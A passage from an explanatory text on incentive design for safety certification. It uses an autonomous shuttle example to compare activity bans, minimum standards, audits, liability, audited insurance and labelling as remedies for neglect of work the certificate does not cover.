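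A company can restrict its sensor engineers' other activities instead of changing their pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that an employer can ban an activity, such as personal phone calls at work, more easily than limit it. The employer should then ban an activity if the hours the worker would choose to spend on it are worth less, on average, than the same hours on the main job.

For example, suppose an hour of sensor care is worth $100. An engineer would spend two hours a week teaching a course, worth $240 to the engineer, and 16 hours consulting for other firms, worth $1,280. The course is worth $120 an hour and the consulting $80, so the company should allow the course and ban the consulting. That holds even if the first two hours of consulting are worth more than the course, because the engineer wouldn't stop after two hours.

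Such bans matter more when performance is hard to measure, because the company can't use a strong reward to keep people on the main job, and bureaucratic rules can be a sensible substitute for bonuses. The shuttle company could forbid managers to move sensor engineers to the proof before a deadline, and the regulator could make this a condition of the certificate. However, managers would then have less flexibility when the proof reveals a problem that only a sensor engineer understands.

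A regulator can also set a minimum for the uncovered work, such as the number of remote supervisors per shuttle or the brake-pad thickness at which the operator must replace the pads. Suppose the certificate requires 1.33 units of covered effort, and the regulator adds a minimum of 0.67 units of sensor care. The company can no longer let sensor care fall to 0.33, but certification now costs it 0.22 instead of 0.17, so a prize of 0.2 is no longer enough. Some companies may therefore decide not to certify, and passengers would lose the proof as well.

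Minimum standards work best for things that inspectors can count and companies can't easily fake, such as worn brake pads. A rule about the number of supervisors is weaker, because a company can meet it by hiring less experienced supervisors or giving supervisors other duties. A minimum standard also gives companies no reason to do more than it requires.

### Audits of the uncovered parts

An audit gives the regulator a measure of sensor care, so it can reward that care directly. Suppose the engineer gets 0.5 per unit of proof work and 0.25 per unit of measured sensor care. The two conditions become

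t1 + 0.5·t2 = 1.5 and t2 + 0.5·t1 = 1.25,

so t1 = 1.17 and t2 = 0.67. The reward has doubled sensor care from 0.33 to its level without any bonus, and proof work has fallen only from 1.33 to 1.17. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit, the joint surplus rises by 0.21 before allowing for the cost of the audit.

Audits are noisy, however. An inspector might visit on a dry day or overlook a loose connector, so the engineer's pay would depend partly on luck. The risk premium for this is ½rα2²σ2², or about 0.03 when rσ2² = 1. The noise would have to be nearly seven times greater to cancel the gain. More generally, under Holmström's "informativeness principle", a new signal is worth using whenever it adds information about what the agent did, however noisy it is. The best reward shrinks as the audit gets noisier, but not to zero. In practice, the regulator must also pay the inspectors, so a sufficiently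 noisy audit won't be worth its cost.

With an audit, the regulator can also reward the proof more strongly. If rσ2² = 1, the best rewards are 0.75 for proof work and 0.5 for sensor care. The engineer still does 1.33 units of proof work, but now does 0.83 units of sensor care.

Random audits save inspectors' time but increase the risk to the company. If the regulator audits one year in ten, it must multiply each audit's stakes by ten to keep the same average reward. The variance of the reward then rises at least tenfold, which raises the risk premium from about 0.03 to roughly 0.31, more than the gain of 0.21. A large company might hardly mind this risk, but frequent audits with low stakes would be better for an individual engineer or a small operator.

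Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposed a different audit rule, in which the principal checks the hard-to-measure work only after the agent has done well on the visible work. Proof work then raises the engineer's chance of being rewarded for good sensors, so the two tasks become complements for the engineer. In a simplified version that ignores risk, if the engineer earns 0.5 per unit of proof work plus an average of 0.25·t1·t2 from these audits, sensor care rises to 0.67 and proof work stays at 1.33.

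This scheme is optimal only under certain conditions. One is that the agent's prudence, which measures how strongly risk makes people save as a precaution, is more than three times the agent's risk aversion. The two are equal in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, so Sinclair-Desgagné's result doesn't apply there. A safety regulator may also dislike leaving the companies with the weakest proofs unaudited. *Incentives in Common Agency* extends the idea to an agent whose principals disagree about how it should divide its effort, as a shuttle company's regulator and shareholders might.

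Companies may improve only while inspectors are present, as American nursing homes did with staffing. Chen and Dillender found that homes with low earlier ratings and homes in more competitive areas added more staff than others. Vaccination rates also rose around inspections, but they didn't fall as suddenly as staffing because vaccinated residents stayed vaccinated. A regulator could therefore concentrate visits on improvements that last, such as new sensors, and use daily payroll records to check the number of supervisors.

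Some unsafe products will pass because tests are noisy. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which analyzes certificates that give AI agents protected access, shows that a certifier who demands more confidence in a noisy test in effect sets a stricter standard. Suppose the limit is ten sensor errors per thousand hours, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 2. A company that wants a 95 percent chance of passing needs a true rate of about 6.7. Yet a company with a true rate of 12 still passes 16 percent of the time. The paper concludes that regulators also need monitoring, liability and the power to suspend certificates.

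### Liability whatever the cause

The law can make the company pay for every accident, whether the cause was the braking controller, a dirty lens or an inattentive supervisor. The company then has a reason to improve each part in proportion to how much the improvement reduces harm. The regulator doesn't have to list the parts in advance or measure each one, and nobody has to decide after a crash which part was at fault.

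Suppose liability adds 0.5 to the company's return on each unit of either kind of work. Without a certificate, the company does 1 unit of each instead of 0.67. If a certificate then requires 1.33 units of covered work, sensor care falls to 0.83, still well above the 0.33 the company would provide without the added liability. This benefit depends on courts not accepting the certificate as a defense.

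This incentive is weaker in practice because accidents are rare. Suppose a shuttle fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $50 million. Better sensor care that halves the risk saves an average of $25,000 a year. But it raises the chance of ten years without an accident only from 99.0 to 99.5 percent, so managers can learn almost nothing from their own record. Managers who expect to move on, and owners whose losses stop at bankruptcy, have even less reason to care.

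Ownership can provide a more regular incentive for some kinds of upkeep. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong reward for current sales is less likely to lead to neglect. A shuttle maker that kept its vehicles and charged airports per trip would similarly bear the cost of damage to them, but the vehicles' resale value wouldn't include the harm to passengers.

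Compulsory insurance would let victims collect more after a large accident. It would also move much of the loss from the company to the insurer, so the company would have less reason to take care unless its premium depended on how careful it was.

### Insuring the people who catch the machine's mistakes

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, studied how this depends on what the insurer checks. The paper concerns professional services such as radiology, where AI can write as fluently as an expert. Clients therefore can no longer judge from a good report whether the provider still has people who can catch the AI's mistakes. The skill of catching them fades without practice, and maintaining it costs money. For the shuttle, the corresponding skill is the remote supervisors' ability to notice trouble and step in.

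Bauer's proposed certificate is a promise to pay a sum D if the AI fails, the staff don't catch the failure and the client can prove it. The promise costs skilled providers less because they expect to pay less often. In Bauer's illustrative scenario, the AI fails in 25 percent of jobs, and clients can prove 60 percent of the failures that the staff miss. Skilled staff catch 84 percent of failures and unskilled staff catch 17 percent. A promise of $1 million per job therefore costs a skilled provider about $24,000 on average and an unskilled one about $124,000.

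Let G be the extra amount that clients would pay for skilled staff. The certificate can separate the two kinds of provider exactly when

k + bH·D ≤ G ≤ k + bF·D.

Here k is the fixed cost of the certificate, and bH and bF are the skilled and unskilled providers' net costs per dollar promised. Skilled providers won't make the promise if G is too small, and unskilled providers will also make it if G is too large.

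Providers can promise only what clients could collect. Insurance raises that amount, but it widens the cost gap between skilled and unskilled providers only if premiums reflect skill. Suppose a provider has $1 million of its own and an insurer adds $9 million. The provider can now promise $10 million and keep a tenth of the risk. If the insurer can't tell skilled staff from unskilled, it charges both kinds of provider the same premium. Their costs then differ only on the tenth they keep, so the gap is still about $100,000. If the insurer audits them perfectly and charges fair premiums, the gap grows to about $1 million.

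This is the paper's central result. The range of G over which one certificate can separate the providers has a maximum width proportional to

W + (1 + λ)qK,

where W is the provider's own capital, K the insurer's, λ the insurer's markup, and q the probability that its audit reveals the provider's skill. Without audits, q is zero and the insurer's capital adds nothing to the width. It can still shift the range toward larger contracts, especially if the insurer charges the whole profession the same rate. Skilled providers then subsidize unskilled ones, which makes the certificate too expensive for small jobs.

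Insurance also weakens the reason to keep staff skilled. A provider that passes more of its risk to an insurer pays more of the insurer's markup and, if the insurer charges every provider the same rate, more of the subsidy. In the scenario, this effect is about 11 times stronger with no audit and the same rate for all than with a perfect audit. Yet an insurer acting alone would choose not to audit, because audits cost money and can end the profitable subsidy. Bauer therefore recommends standards that make the quality of an insurer's audits visible enough that providers will pay for the audits.

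The results come from a model, and Bauer says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. Even when everyone's interests count, the best audit in the scenario reveals a provider's skill only 8 percent of the time, because audits are expensive. The model also allows an outcome in which nobody offers the certificate. A shuttle would fail far less often than once in four jobs, so an insurer would have few claims to learn from and would need to rely almost entirely on audits. These could include drills that test whether supervisors notice a simulated sensor fault. If the insurer judged those drills with the same AI system the shuttle company uses, it might miss the same mistakes.

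Still, the central result is useful to a regulator. Requiring shuttle companies to buy more insurance would help compensate victims, but it wouldn't show which companies had kept good supervisors unless the insurers checked.

### Publishing the boundary or withholding the label

If buyers read too much into a certificate, the regulator can publish exactly what the proof covers. In the earlier example of buyers' misplaced trust, this would raise sensor care from 0.3 to 0.5 but not to the original 0.67, because the proof would still take up the engineers' time.

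Kobeissi calls the gap between what developers say they have verified and what they have verified "verification theatre". After Kobeissi's first findings, Cryspen began revising its documentation and said that developers must record the verification status of each addition to its code. But somebody also has to check the published list of what has been verified, because proofs can be faulty. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported one such proof. A regulator could rerun the proofs and compare the results with the list using few resources. The regulator would still need an expert to explain to an airport why an unproved sensor matters.

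A stricter regulator could refuse to certify any vehicle until its maker had dealt with the sensors as well as the brakes. *Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) gives a theoretical reason to do so. It studies activities that, much like brakes and sensors, are substitutes for the agent but complements for the principal. The best contract gives large rewards only for success on several activities together, so the agent also comes to treat them as complements.

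For example, suppose a braking proof costs a company $3 million and a good sensor program costs $4 million. If separate labels for them are worth $5 million and $3 million, the company earns $2 million by doing only the proof and $1 million by doing both, so it neglects the sensors. If the only label available is a joint one worth $8 million, it does both. But a company whose sensor program would cost $6 million does neither for the joint label, because the two together would cost $9 million, and its passengers lose the useful braking proof it would have done for a separate label.

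Whitmeyer offers a different argument against certifying small achievements. In the model, a free default label for everyone near the bottom is better than certifying every difference in quality. Removing the lowest distinctions reduces what everyone above them must spend to stand out, while buyers lose very little information. This argument applies only loosely to safety, because spending in the model shows quality without improving it. Work on a braking proof can prevent accidents, so reducing it isn't necessarily a gain.

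As a compromise, the certifier could state that the braking controller has a proof and the sensors don't, but reserve the word "certified" for the whole vehicle. Companies would keep some reward for partial proofs, and buyers would be less likely to assume that a partial proof means the shuttle is safe. The whole-vehicle certificate would need a sensor standard that companies can realistically meet, or they would have little reason to do safety work beyond the braking proof.

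### Matching responses to causes

| Cause of neglect | Most suitable response | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same engineers work on the proof and the sensors | Separate teams, or limits on moving sensor staff | The teams' work may not fit together |
| The certificate demands too much covered work, and nobody can check the rest | A lower bar for the covered part | Fewer proved requirements, and less sensor care if the tasks are complements |
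| The company saves money on maintenance or supervision | Minimum standards with continuous records | No reason to exceed the minimum, and some companies may not certify |
| Outsiders can't see how well the sensors work | Random audits with rewards or penalties | Noise, inspection costs and temporary improvements |
| The company bears too little of the harm | Liability whatever the cause, backed by insurers who audit | Rare accidents teach managers little, and insurers may not want to audit |
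| Buyers think the proof covers the whole shuttle | A published boundary and a separate whole-vehicle label | Buyers need expertise, and a strict label may discourage partial proofs |
| Staff think the proof will catch sensor errors | Training in what the proof assumes | Little effect on staff who understand the proof but gain from neglecting the sensors |
| Staff or inspectors falsify records | Independent measurements by auditors whom the company can't choose | More expensive inspections |
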